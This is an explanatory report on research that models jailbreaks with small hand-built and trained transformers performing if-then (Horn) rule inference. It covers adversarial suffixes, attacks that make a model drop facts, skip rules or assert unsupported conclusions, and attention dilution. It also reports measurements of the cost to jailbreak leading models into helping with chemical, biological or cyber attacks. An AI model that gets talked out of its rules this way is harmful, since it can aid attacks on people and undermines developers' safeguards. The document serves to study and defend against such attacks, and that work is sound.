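# Small transformers trained on formal logic as models of jailbreaks

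## Jailbreaks, if-then rules and what it means to break one

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, break rules that its developers want it to follow. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have studied jailbreaks indirectly, using small transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. They write the rules as statements of formal logic, build transformers small enough that a person can work out on paper what every number in them does, and look for inputs that make these networks break a rule. They hope that large models fail for some of the same reasons as these small ones.

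### Rules in the prompt and rules in the weights

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines a jailbreak as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The attack is "direct" because the attacker is the user. If someone instead hides instructions in a web page or document that the model later processes, NIST calls it indirect prompt injection. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a request that the model play a character who has no scruples. Others are found by a search algorithm that tries one string of characters after another until the model starts to comply. The resulting string often looks like gibberish, and is called an adversarial suffix because attackers append it to their request. The small models imitate this form of attack.

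Developers have not solved the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers found one in every system they examined, although the search was taking experts longer than before for some models. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of getting four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts.

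A jailbreak can get around rules in the prompt or in the model itself. A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that the model receives before the user's input. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) call an instruction a guardrail if one can check objectively whether an answer obeys it. For example, "Respond only in English" is a guardrail, but "be humorous" is not. They found an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt in the real system prompts they collected from two sites for custom assistants.

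Other rules do not appear in the prompt. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, for example by having people rate its answers and then adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output) to make highly rated answers more likely. A model trained this way will normally refuse to explain how to build a bomb even if its system prompt is empty. Companies write down the behaviour they are training for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can, and sets out a chain of command for cases where instructions conflict. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

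A rule in the prompt occupies particular positions in the input, so researchers can measure how heavily the model draws on those positions while it writes. They can't do this for a trained refusal, which has no position in the input. *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025), which set up the logical approach, studies only rules in the prompt and lists this among its limitations. Still, the two kinds of rule are not wholly separate. Mu and colleagues point out that no code gives the system prompt priority over the user; models learn that priority in training, just as they learn to refuse. Obedience to a written rule is therefore also learned, and an attacker can target that learned behavior as well as the rule itself.

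Models can also break rules when nobody is attacking them. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 if-then guardrails, each requiring the model to output a certain text under a certain condition. They then sent messages that met the conditions. Nothing in the test was hostile, and no two instructions conflicted. Models from early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, handled a few guardrails reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number rose. Newer models may well do better. Still, the test shows that models can fail at the basic task of following the rules in a prompt, which is a reason to ask how a transformer performs that task.

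### What a transformer layer does

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. An input of N tokens becomes a table with N rows and d columns. The network passes this table through a stack of layers, 12 in the GPT-2 model that Xue and colleagues use and 32 in Meta's Llama 3 8B. After the last layer it predicts the next token from the bottom row, appends that token to the input and starts again. A suffix is a convenient place for an attack because it comes directly before the answer, and every token of the answer can draw on it.

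Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between rows. The layer multiplies every row by three matrices of weights to get three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update row i, it takes the query of row i and the key of some row j, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is a raw score for how much row j matters to row i. In language models a mask removes all rows that come later in the text, so that a token can draw only on itself and on what precedes it. A function by the name of softmax then converts the raw scores z₁, …, z_N into attention weights:

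weight of row j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_N))

The weights are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The layer takes the weighted average of the value vectors and adds it to row i.

If three rows have raw scores of 2, 2 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Adding the same number to all three scores doesn't change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. If the scores are 10, 10 and 0, the first two rows get almost exactly half each and the third gets about 0.00002. So when the gap is large enough, softmax splits nearly all the weight evenly among the rows with the top score and gives the others almost none. Adding a fourth row with a score of 2 to the first example lowers the weight of each leading row from 0.47 to 0.32, although their scores are the same.

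An attacker who can add rows can therefore reduce the weight on a rule without changing the rule itself. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes instruction following as a competition between the rules in the instruction and those introduced by the rest of the input, with attention determining which dominate.

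The second part of the layer is the feedforward step, in which a small network computes a correction from each row separately and adds it to that row. Such a network can, for example, round entries close to 1 to 1 and entries close to 0 to 0. Full-sized models run many copies of the attention step in parallel in each layer. Each copy has its own weights and is called a head. The small models below have one layer and one head.

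### Horn rules and forward chaining

Guardrails often take the form "if P and Q, then R". The plain-language account of *Logicbreaks* on DebugML gives the example of a safety prompt that tells the model to reject a query if the user is not an administrator and asks about building bombs. Propositional Horn logic is a system for rules of this shape. The letters stand for propositions, which are statements that are either true or false. The part before "then" is the antecedent, which may join several propositions with "and", and the part after it is the consequent. Logicians also write "if P and Q, then R" as "not P, or not Q, or R". They call a list of alternatives like this a Horn clause if at most one of them lacks a "not". Propositional Horn logic is simple, but it leaves out, for example, rules about "all" or "some" things.

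Xue and colleagues illustrate the logic with Minecraft, a video game in which players make items from other items according to recipes. A player has a sheep and a log. The recipes are that a sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick together give a fishing rod. With A for Sheep, B for Wool, C for String, D for Log, E for Stick and F for Fishing Rod, the rules are

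A→B, B→C, D→E, C∧E→F

where ∧ means "and", and the facts at the start are {A, D}. The game itself uses up ingredients. The logic does not, so it is best to read each letter as "I can get this item": a player who could get a sheep before making wool still counts as able to get one afterwards.

Forward chaining finds what the player can make by repeatedly applying every rule whose conditions hold, until nothing new follows. The proof state is the set of statements taken as true at a given step. We can write it as a list of zeros and ones, with one place for each letter from A to F.

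| Step | Proof state | Zeros and ones | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {A, D} | 100100 | the given facts |
| 1 | {A, B, D, E} | 110110 | B from A→B, E from D→E |
| 2 | {A, B, C, D, E} | 111110 | C from B→C |
| 3 | {A, B, C, D, E, F} | 111111 | F from C∧E→F |

A fourth round adds nothing, so the procedure stops. Wool and the stick both appear in step 1 because forward chaining applies all applicable rules at once, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. Rules also continue to apply after they are first used. For example, A→B applies in every round, but after the first it only derives B again.

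Rules have a binary form too. Xue and colleagues write each one as a pair (α, β), where α marks the conditions and β the conclusion, so that C∧E→F becomes (001010, 000001). If Γ is the set of rules and s the current proof state, one round of forward chaining is

Apply[Γ](s) = s ∨ (every β whose α is contained in s)

with ∨ for "or", place by place: a place in the new state holds a 1 if it held one before or if some applicable rule puts one there. As every round except the last adds at least one statement, a problem with n statements is finished after at most n productive rounds. For a computer this is easy work. If a language model gets such a problem wrong, the difficulty of the logic is a poor excuse.

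### Three ways to go wrong

Starting from the given facts, a model produces a sequence of proof states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It reasons correctly if forward chaining yields the same sequence. Xue and colleagues use three properties to classify the ways a sequence can be wrong. Suppose the model has correctly reached {A, B, D, E} in the crafting example. The next state should be {A, B, C, D, E}.

A sequence is monotone if no fact is lost, meaning that each state s_t is contained in the next state s_(t+1). A model that goes from {A, B, D, E} to {B, C, D, E} violates this because it drops A (the sheep), even though it correctly derives C (the string).

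It is maximal if the model applies every applicable rule, so that whenever s_t contains a rule's conditions α, s_(t+1) contains its conclusion β. Suppose the model is given {A, B, D, E} and outputs the same state. It has kept every fact and added no false ones, but it has failed to apply B→C even though the state contains B (wool). This error is easy to miss because the state also repeats when forward chaining has finished. The player would be told that string and a fishing rod can't be made.

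A step is sound if every statement in s_(t+1) is either already in s_t or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions s_t contains. A jump from {A, B, D, E} straight to {A, B, C, D, E, F} is unsound, because the rule for the fishing rod needs string and the earlier state had none. The player can make a fishing rod one round later, so the final answer would be right, but this requirement applies to every step, not just the outcome. Soundness also rules out conclusions that no rule supports, as in the example on DebugML where the model claims it can make gray dye from string, although no recipe allows this.

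Each property has an attack to match: fact amnesia breaks monotonicity, rule suppression maximality and state coercion soundness.

Xue and colleagues prove that there are no other ways to fail. By their theorem, a sequence is monotone, maximal and sound exactly when forward chaining generates it from the same rules and facts. One direction follows from the definition of Apply[Γ]. Its output contains the old state, so it loses no fact. The output also contains the conclusion of every applicable rule, so it skips no rule. It contains nothing else, so every addition has support.

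For the other direction, take any sequence that has all three properties and compare s_(t+1) with Apply[Γ](s_t). By soundness, everything in s_(t+1) comes from the old state or from an applicable rule, and so

s_(t+1) ⊆ Apply[Γ](s_t)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". By monotonicity s_(t+1) includes the whole old state, and by maximality it includes the conclusion of every applicable rule. Old state and conclusions together make up Apply[Γ](s_t), which gives

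Apply[Γ](s_t) ⊆ s_(t+1)

Two sets that contain each other are equal. Both sequences start from the same facts and agree at every step, so they are the same sequence.

The rest of the research depends on this theorem. Any departure from correct inference must break at least one of the three properties, so attacks on all three cover every type of failure that the logic allows. An observer who has the rules and two successive states can also identify which properties were broken. A single step can break more than one. If the model in the example had dropped the wool but kept the sheep, it would have broken two, because a fact would be missing and A→B, which still applied, should have restored it. A model can lose a fact without also skipping a rule only when no applicable rule supports that fact, as with the sheep and the log here. One of Xue and colleagues' examples of state coercion goes from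 {A, D} directly to {F}, which adds an unsupported fishing rod, drops both starting items and ignores two applicable recipes.

### Three levels of model

The definitions so far fit any program that produces a sequence of proof states. The research applies them to models at three levels.

The model at the bottom is the theoretical reasoner, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Xue and colleagues set its weights by hand so that it carries out forward chaining. Its input is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each rule and a row for the facts. Because every weight is known, one can prove what the network will do, including after an attacker adds rows to the table.

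The learned reasoner has the same size and receives the same kind of table as the hand-set one, but its weights come from training on examples, so the guarantee no longer applies. The hand-set weights show that a network of this size can do forward chaining. They don't show whether training finds those weights or others that produce the same answers in a different way, and DebugML acknowledges that it has no proof on this point. The attacks therefore have to be tried on the trained network to see how often they work.

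The third level consists of full language models. Xue and colleagues used GPT-2, which they trained further on crafting recipes, and the versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 and 8 billion weights. All of them are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A language model receives words, so researchers have to search its vectors for the proof state, if it has one. An attack on the small reasoners can add a row of any numbers, including large negative ones that correspond to no statement. Against GPT-2, the attacker has to choose from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it is far from obvious that any of them has the same effect as a negative number.

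To apply to large language models, a result has to carry over twice, first from weights set by hand to weights learned in training, and then from tables of zeros and ones to ordinary text. It could carry over the first time but not the second. Xue and colleagues describe the link between their theory and large language models as only correlational, and warn against drawing definitive conclusions about the large models from the small ones. Which of the account of how a transformer applies a rule, the attacks and the defence carry over at each step?

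## How a one-layer transformer applies if-then rules

The theoretical reasoner carries out one round of forward chaining per run and outputs the next proof state. For another round, that state goes into the input table as an extra row and the network runs again, much as a language model does after each new token.

### Rules and facts as rows

With n statements, each row of the table has 2n entries. A rule is a row (α, β), with its conditions in the first half and its conclusion in the second. A proof state s becomes the row (0, s), where 0 stands for n zeros. A rule without conditions always applies, so this row acts as a rule that asserts everything known so far. Because facts and rules share one format, the network needs no separate mechanism for storing facts.

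The crafting example has six statements, from A (sheep) to F (fishing rod), so its rows have twelve places. The table below lists the input and the two rows that later rounds append. The last three columns contain the raw attention scores, which the next subsection explains.

| Row | α | β | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 100000 | 010000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B→C | 010000 | 001000 | −λ | 0 | 0 |
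| D→E | 000100 | 000010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C∧E→F | 001010 | 000001 | −2λ | −λ | 0 |
| starting facts | 000000 | 100100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| state after round 1 | 000000 | 110110 | | 0 | 0 |
| state after round 2 | 000000 | 111110 | | | 0 |

States from earlier rounds stay in the table. They cause no logical errors, because whatever was true then is still true, but they take up attention.

### Checking the conditions

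Attention compares rows only by multiplying entries and adding up the products, so the check whether a rule applies has to take that form. Xue and colleagues use the fact that

(s − 1)ᵀα = 0 exactly when α is contained in s

The 1 stands for a list of n ones, and the raised T means "multiply place by place and add up". Subtracting 1 from every place of s turns true statements into 0 and false ones into −1. Multiplying by α keeps only the places for the rule's conditions, so the result is minus the number of missing conditions. In round 1 the state is {A, D}, and the fishing-rod rule C∧E→F gets −2 because string and stick are both missing. In round 2 the player has the stick, so the rule gets −1.

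The attention weight matrices that compute this are mostly zeros. The query matrix copies s from the second half of the bottom row. The layer then adds a constant vector, the query bias, to every query, which subtracts 1 from each entry of s. The key matrix copies α from the first half of each row and multiplies it by a positive number λ. Each row's raw score is then λ(s − 1)ᵀα, which is 0 for an applicable rule and −λ or less for any other. The value matrix copies β and multiplies it by another positive number, μ.

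The layer updates every row of the table this way, but the next state comes only from the updated bottom row. The network has no information about position, so shuffling the rules doesn't change the result.

### An even split over the applicable rows

Softmax then splits the attention almost evenly among the applicable rows, because all the others score at least λ lower. Xue and colleagues prove that with N rows, each weight differs from an even split by at most N·e^(−λ). This bound shrinks exponentially as λ grows, and at λ = 10, e^(−λ) is about 0.00005.

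Theorists call the perfectly even split average-hard attention. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), which Xue co-authored, collects techniques for programming transformers by hand. It points out that computers store numbers with limited precision, so if the gap is large enough, e^(−λ) rounds to zero and softmax gives exactly this split. It also cites earlier work arguing that average-hard attention realistically approximates how trained transformers behave.

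If m rows apply, each gets a weight of about 1/m. Attention multiplies that weight by the row's value μβ, adds up the results and adds the total to the bottom row. The second half of the bottom row becomes

s + ρ·Σβ, with ρ = μ/m

where the sum runs over the applicable rows. The summary formula in the main text of *Logicbreaks* leaves out ρ and adds up the β directly. The factor appears in the appendix, and it is the reason why the input can't be arbitrarily long.

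### A sum in place of "or"

Forward chaining joins the old state and the new conclusions with "or". Attention can't compute this directly because it only forms weighted averages, but the sum can substitute for it. If no applicable row supports a statement, the sum adds nothing to that statement's place. If one or more rows support it, the sum adds a positive number, whose size makes no logical difference. The substitution works as long as no entry of β is negative, and an attacker can exploit this requirement.

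The feedforward block then turns these sums back into zeros and ones. For a value x in any place of the row, its output together with x itself is

- 0 if x is at most 1/3,
- 3x − 1 if x lies between 1/3 and 2/3,
- 1 if x is at least 2/3.

Xue and colleagues state that four hidden units per place are enough to compute this. Yang and colleagues' general recipe for functions made of straight pieces gives suitable weights. With ReLU(x) for the larger of x and 0, the function is

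x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

The first three terms cancel, which removes the old value that a transformer layer always carries forward. The last two form a ramp that starts at 1/3 and levels off at 2/3. Each of the 2n places uses four units, for a total of 8n, or four times the width of the row.

### The crafting example in numbers

In round 1, three rows apply: A→B, D→E and the starting facts. If μ = 5 and λ is so large that inapplicable rows get no attention, each of the three contributes with a factor of ρ = 5/3. Wool (B) and the stick (E) have one supporting row each and get 1.67. The sheep (A) and the log (D) get the same amount from the facts row, in addition to the 1 they already had in s. String (C) and the fishing rod (F) get nothing.

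| Round | Applicable rows | ρ | A | B | C | D | E | F | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5/3 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 110110 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 111110 |
| 3 | 7 | 5/7 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 2.43 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 0.71 | 111111 |

In round 2, B→C also applies and the table includes the state from round 1, so attention is split among five rows. String is new and has one supporting row, so its value is exactly 1. In round 3, all seven rows apply. The fishing rod depends on a single rule, whose contribution has fallen to 5/7 (about 0.71), but this is still above 2/3, so the rod counts as craftable. The three states therefore match those of forward chaining.

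Only new conclusions are vulnerable here, because they start at 0 and may have just one rule supporting them. Established facts are safe because they start at 1 and the records of earlier states keep adding to that value.

### Why the input cannot be too long

The example fails if the player also has a brick and there is a recipe that turns bricks into stone stairs. This recipe has nothing to do with fishing rods, but it applies in every round and takes a share of the attention. In round 3, eight rows now apply instead of seven, so ρ drops to 5/8 and the fishing rod gets 0.625. The feedforward block turns this into 0.875, which is neither true nor false. If 15 rows applied, ρ would be 1/3, and a new conclusion with a single supporting row would come out as 0. The network would then skip an applicable rule, which violates maximality even without an attack.

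Every round, the network appends its own record as a row that always applies, so a long derivation also dilutes the attention, even if the number of rules stays the same.

For a new conclusion to reach 2/3 with one supporting row, μ must be at least two thirds of the number of applicable rows. A larger μ therefore allows more applicable rows, and μ = 5 allows up to seven. Any fixed μ fails for some longer input, so one has to set a maximum length N_max and then choose μ to suit it.

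Raising μ also amplifies the small amount of attention that leaks to inapplicable rows. If λ were only 1 in round 1 of the original example, the rule B→C, whose condition does not yet hold, would get a weight of about 0.105. Multiplied by μ = 5, this puts 0.53 in the place for string. The feedforward block turns that into 0.58, so string would count as partly obtained before the player has any wool. With λ = 2, the leaked value is 0.21, which rounds to 0. A network with a larger μ needs a larger λ to keep such values below 1/3.

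Setting μ = N_max and λ to at least ln(3·N_max²), or about 15 for a table of 1,000 rows, works for every input of up to N_max rows. No score exceeds 0, so an applicable row gets a weight of at least 1/N, where N is the actual number of rows, and any conclusion it supports receives at least N_max/N, which is 1 or more. A statement that should stay false receives at most μ·N·e^(−λ) from leakage, which is no more than 1/3. The values for old facts stay at 1 or higher. After rounding, every place is exactly 0 or 1, so no error carries into the next round.

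Xue and colleagues let both λ and μ grow at least in proportion to N_max. For λ this is much faster than necessary, since logarithmic growth would be enough, but their theorem only requires that suitable values exist. Yang and colleagues find similar logarithmic growth in a simpler task, where a transformer retrieves a single 0 or 1 from a known position among at most N. In that task, a gap of log(8N) is enough to round the result correctly.

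### The theorem

Fix the number of statements n and any maximum length N_max greater than 2. Xue and colleagues prove that there is a transformer with

- one layer and one attention head,
- rows of width d = 2n,
- a feedforward block of width 4d, and
- no layer normalisation,

such that for any set of rules Γ and any starting facts s₀, the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T that it generates are monotone, maximal and sound, provided that T plus the number of rules is less than N_max. In other words, they are exactly the states of forward chaining. The crafting example has four rules and takes three rounds, so N_max = 8 is enough.

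The weights depend on n and N_max but not on the rules, which the network receives only as input. A single set of weights therefore works for every rulebook of the permitted size, just as a language model is supposed to follow whatever system prompt a company writes. Increasing N_max changes the values of λ and μ but adds no weights. With the feedforward weights given above, a reasoner for six statements has 1,644 weights, 144 of which are nonzero.

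The construction omits layer normalisation, a step in standard transformers that rescales each row to a fixed average and spread. Xue and colleagues say that leaving it out simplifies the construction without making the network more powerful. But the weights in the proof would have to change in a network with this step, because normalisation would shrink the large values that carry the conclusions past the threshold of 2/3. Yang and colleagues describe a common workaround in which each number is stored next to its negative, so that the row's average is zero and normalisation can only stretch or shrink the row. That would double the width, and the thresholds would have to allow for rows of different scale. This matters later in the report because GPT-2 uses layer normalisation.

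### What a result about capacity shows

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist. So if a trained network of this architecture makes mistakes on inputs within the length limit, the fault must lie in the weights that training found. This is useful for studying jailbreaks because it rules out the explanation that the network was too small to follow the rules.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find these weights, or any others that work for every rulebook. Trained networks of this width do reach high accuracy on Xue and colleagues' test problems, but that is a weaker property than working for every rulebook. The theorem also doesn't prove that 2n is the minimum width.

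Xue and colleagues also show that other weights work besides the ones in their proof. Multiplying the query matrix by the transposed key matrix gives a 2n × 2n table of numbers that determines the raw scores. Half of these numbers only multiply the first half of the bottom row, which is always zero, so they can take any value without changing any output. For six statements, that is 72 of the 144 numbers. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same correct answers, and it is impossible to tell from the answers alone which set training has produced.

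Training can also be an obstacle. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, cite earlier results on functions that require sequential steps. Training a transformer to compute such a function in a single pass can take an exponential number of iterations, whereas training it to write out the steps is efficient. The reasoner writes out every proof state, so it falls under the efficient case. Other work, such as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), proves theorems about what training finds, but Xue and colleagues have none for Horn rules. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey capacity results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and call relating them to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

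### Other results on what transformers can compute

Writing out the intermediate states is probably unavoidable. Theorems in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can, in one pass, solve only problems in TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. Deciding what follows from a set of Horn rules is P-complete, meaning that every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time reduces to it. If such a transformer could do this in one pass for inputs of any size, TC⁰ would contain all of those problems. Nobody has ruled that out, but most researchers think it is false. Vompa and Tammet draw the same conclusion for Horn rules.

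A single round of forward chaining is much easier to compute than the whole process. Each entry of the new state is an "or" over rules, and each rule is an "and" over its conditions, so a circuit of small fixed depth is enough. The reasoner computes one round in each pass and works through the long chain of dependencies by looping. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers with average-hard attention can solve exactly the polynomial-time problems if they may write a polynomial number of intermediate steps. Forward chaining fits within this limit because it needs at most n productive rounds. Xue and colleagues add an exact size for one specific task, whereas most other results only describe how size grows.

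The later hand-set transformer in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) also uses its transcript as memory. It appends the results of each instruction to its text, and later steps look up the most recent entry for the value they need. The Horn reasoner instead averages over all its old states. This allows it to use only one layer, but each old state receives a share of the attention.

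*Differentiable Horn Programs* (Mejri, 2026) implements the same logic in a network that isn't a transformer. The rules are in the network's weights instead of its input, so each new rulebook needs new weights, and Mejri also gives explicit formulas for them. The update can only raise a statement's value, so the network can't lose a fact, whatever its weights are. However, its smooth gates never close completely, so every statement's value rises slightly in every round, even if the statement is false. Since nothing resets the values to 0, false statements eventually count as true. Mejri proves that the answers are correct for a limited number of rounds, at least 360,000 if no statement is the conclusion of more than ten rules. The transformer removes these small errors after each round, and its limit comes from the length of the input instead. Mejri, too, warns that gradient descent, the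 usual training method, may not find the weights he constructs.

One layer is enough for the Horn reasoner partly because of how the input is arranged. Yang and colleagues report that a single-layer transformer can't perform some simple-looking tasks unless its size grows with the length of the input. Two such tasks are finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and repeating whatever came after it, and checking whether brackets are properly nested. These tasks require the network to relate several positions to one another. In the reasoner's table, a rule's conditions and conclusion already share a row, so the network only has to compare that row with the bottom one. In the English version of the crafting problem, the rule "If I have Wool, then I can create String" is spread over nine words, and a language model has to combine the information about wool and string before it can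 make a similar comparison.

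## Whether small trained transformers learn the rules or a shortcut

Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers match the examples, but many different procedures can usually produce those answers. The network may check every rule's conditions, as the theoretical reasoner does, or it may use a shortcut, a regularity in the training problems that leads to the right answer without the rules. The difference matters for research on jailbreaks because an attack can only stop a network from following rules if the network was following them.

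### Training the learned reasoners

Xue and colleagues built their learned reasoners by cutting GPT-2 down to one layer and one attention head. They switched off its position encoding, which marks each token's position in the input, and kept layer normalisation, which the hand-set network lacks. They trained each network for 8,192 steps on batches of 512 examples, about 4.2 million examples in total, which took about an hour on a single graphics card.

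Every example contains 32 rules and a single starting fact, A. Six of the rules always form the same pattern. Three of them have A as their only condition, and their conclusions are B, C and D respectively. The other three each have two conditions: B∧C→E, C∧D→F and E∧F→G.

The letters no longer stand for crafting items. They are roles, which Xue and colleagues give to statements picked at random from the n available. The other 26 rules are random: each statement becomes a condition with probability 3/n and a conclusion with the same probability. Xue and colleagues then add an eighth statement, H, to the conditions of all 26. No applicable rule ever establishes H, so none of the 26 ever applies, and the correct proof states are always

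{A}, {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, D, E, F}, {A, B, C, D, E, F, G}

They fixed the pattern because rules drawn independently of one another rarely produce an interesting sequence of states.

A predicted state counts as correct only if all n places are right. Accuracy is high in all three rounds for networks with a width d of at least 2n, the width in the encoding theorem, and begins to fall for narrower networks. Xue and colleagues conclude that their theorem is tight. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, since a narrow network may also fail because training did not find weights that would work.

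### What these problems leave untested

The standard is strict, and the random rules make the task harder than the fixed pattern suggests. A network that simply applied every rule would fail. But the examples are all alike in several respects that matter for inference.

In each of the three rules with two conditions (B∧C→E, C∧D→F and E∧F→G), both conditions become true in the same round. For example, B∧C→E has neither condition while A is the only fact, and has both one round later. A network that treated "and" as "or" would therefore handle the whole pattern correctly. The mistake can show up only when a random rule combines a true condition with the missing H.

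Long rules never apply in this data either. The rules in the pattern have one or two conditions and one conclusion, while the random ones average about four conditions and three conclusions. A network could ignore every rule with three or more conditions, or every rule with several conclusions, and make no mistakes on this data. Given a rulebook with longer rules, either shortcut would make it skip rules that apply.

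Counting the records of earlier states, every example also has 4 applicable rows in round 1, 7 in round 2 and 9 in round 3. A learned reasoner only has to handle these three numbers, while the hand-set network can handle any number up to its length limit. The correct state changes in every round, so the learned reasoner never has to detect that nothing new follows.

High accuracy on such data therefore shows only that training can produce a network that performs three rounds of inference on this family of problems. That is enough for some purposes. Xue and colleagues, for example, study how to make a network disobey rules of the kind it was trained on, and they attack it on the same family of problems. But if the network uses a shortcut, a successful attack may exploit a weakness in the shortcut that a network with proper inference would not have.

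### Near-perfect scores that did not carry over

Earlier work gives reason for caution. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, a set of models that receive facts and rules in simple English, such as "Big people are rough," and label a statement true or false. The models were versions of RoBERTa, a language model already trained on ordinary text, and they got about 99% of new problems right. A model trained on problems with up to three reasoning steps also scored 97.6% on problems with five steps, but one trained on up to two steps scored only 37.2%.

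Clark and colleagues then deleted one sentence at a time from problems whose answer was "true". When the sentence was irrelevant, the model correctly kept its answer almost every time. When the proof needed the sentence, the answer should always have changed to "false", but it did so only 81% of the time. In the remaining cases the model still answered "true" without support, which is a failure of soundness. Gaps in the training data also led to errors. On a handwritten rulebook about electrical circuits, the model trained on the deepest problems scored 76.7%, and nearly all its errors were on a type of question that was very rare in training. Clark and colleagues left open whether the models were reasoning at all.

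Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined this question with BERT, another language model, in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Their problems use only Horn rules with one to three conditions, and the answer is again true or false. They first set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer after the first performs one round of forward chaining. With these weights, the network solved every problem of up to ten steps, so BERT, like the theoretical reasoner, had enough capacity to apply the rules.

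Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT on problems from two generators. The rule-first generator draws facts and rules at random and computes which statements follow. The label-first generator assigns truth values to the statements and then draws facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every problem in the space. The researchers used 560,000 problems from each generator, setting some aside for testing, and measured accuracy separately for each number of reasoning steps.

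| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule-first | rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| rule-first | label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| label-first | label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| label-first | rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| both | both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| both | altered label-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

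Guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Even after training on both generators, accuracy fell again when Zhang and colleagues changed the label-first generator so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs. The rules of logic were the same throughout, so a network that had learned them should have done equally well on every row.

### Where the shortcuts come from

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules. Adding a rule can create new conclusions but never removes any, so a statement is more likely to be true when there are many rules. The answer was "true" in 92.7% of rule-first problems with 80 rules, so a network can score well on these without reading the rules. A statement is also more likely to be true when there are more facts, and less likely when the rules are longer on average, because a rule with many conditions is less likely to apply.

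To check whether BERT used the number of rules to predict answers, the researchers discarded problems until "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. The original network's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this balanced set. A network trained on the balanced set did better on label-first problems, scoring 68.1% at six steps instead of 57.3%, but this is still far from correct inference.

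Removing all such cues is impractical. Take rule-first problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and an average rule length between 2.65 and 2.75, where each fact counts as a rule of length one. The answer is "true" in 99.1% of them. Balancing this group means discarding "true" problems until they are as few as the "false" ones, which leaves 1.8% of the original number. Ending up with the same amount of data would require generating about 56 times as many problems, and this group covers only one combination of values for three cues. Later designers tried to weaken the cues instead. For example, *RobustLR* (2022), a test of logical reasoning that includes negation, changed its sampling method for this purpose.

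The number of rules and facts never varies in Xue and colleagues' data, so a model cannot use it as a shortcut. The model could still learn a shortcut from the data's fixed pattern.

### Writing out the steps

BERT also had to give the final answer in one pass, whereas the learned reasoner writes out every proof state. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) trained a ten-layer transformer on two versions of rule-first problems, one with only the answer and one with the forward-chaining steps written out. The version with steps reached an accuracy of 1.0 on new rule-first problems and 0.999 on label-first problems, which were not in its training data. Their problems were somewhat smaller than Zhang and colleagues', with at most 20 statements and 40 rules. Still, most of the failure from 2022 disappeared once the network only had to learn a single step and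 repeat it.

This is the best evidence that networks like the learned reasoner can acquire something close to forward chaining, but it comes from a much larger network trained on far more varied problems than Xue and colleagues used.

György and colleagues argue that an accuracy of 0.999 still falls short, because deduction requires exact learning, meaning correct answers on every possible input, and good average performance does not guarantee this. With 2,048 test problems, 0.999 corresponds to about two errors. Even a perfect score on that many problems would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.15%. An error rate that small may be harmless in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for inputs that fail and needs to find only one.

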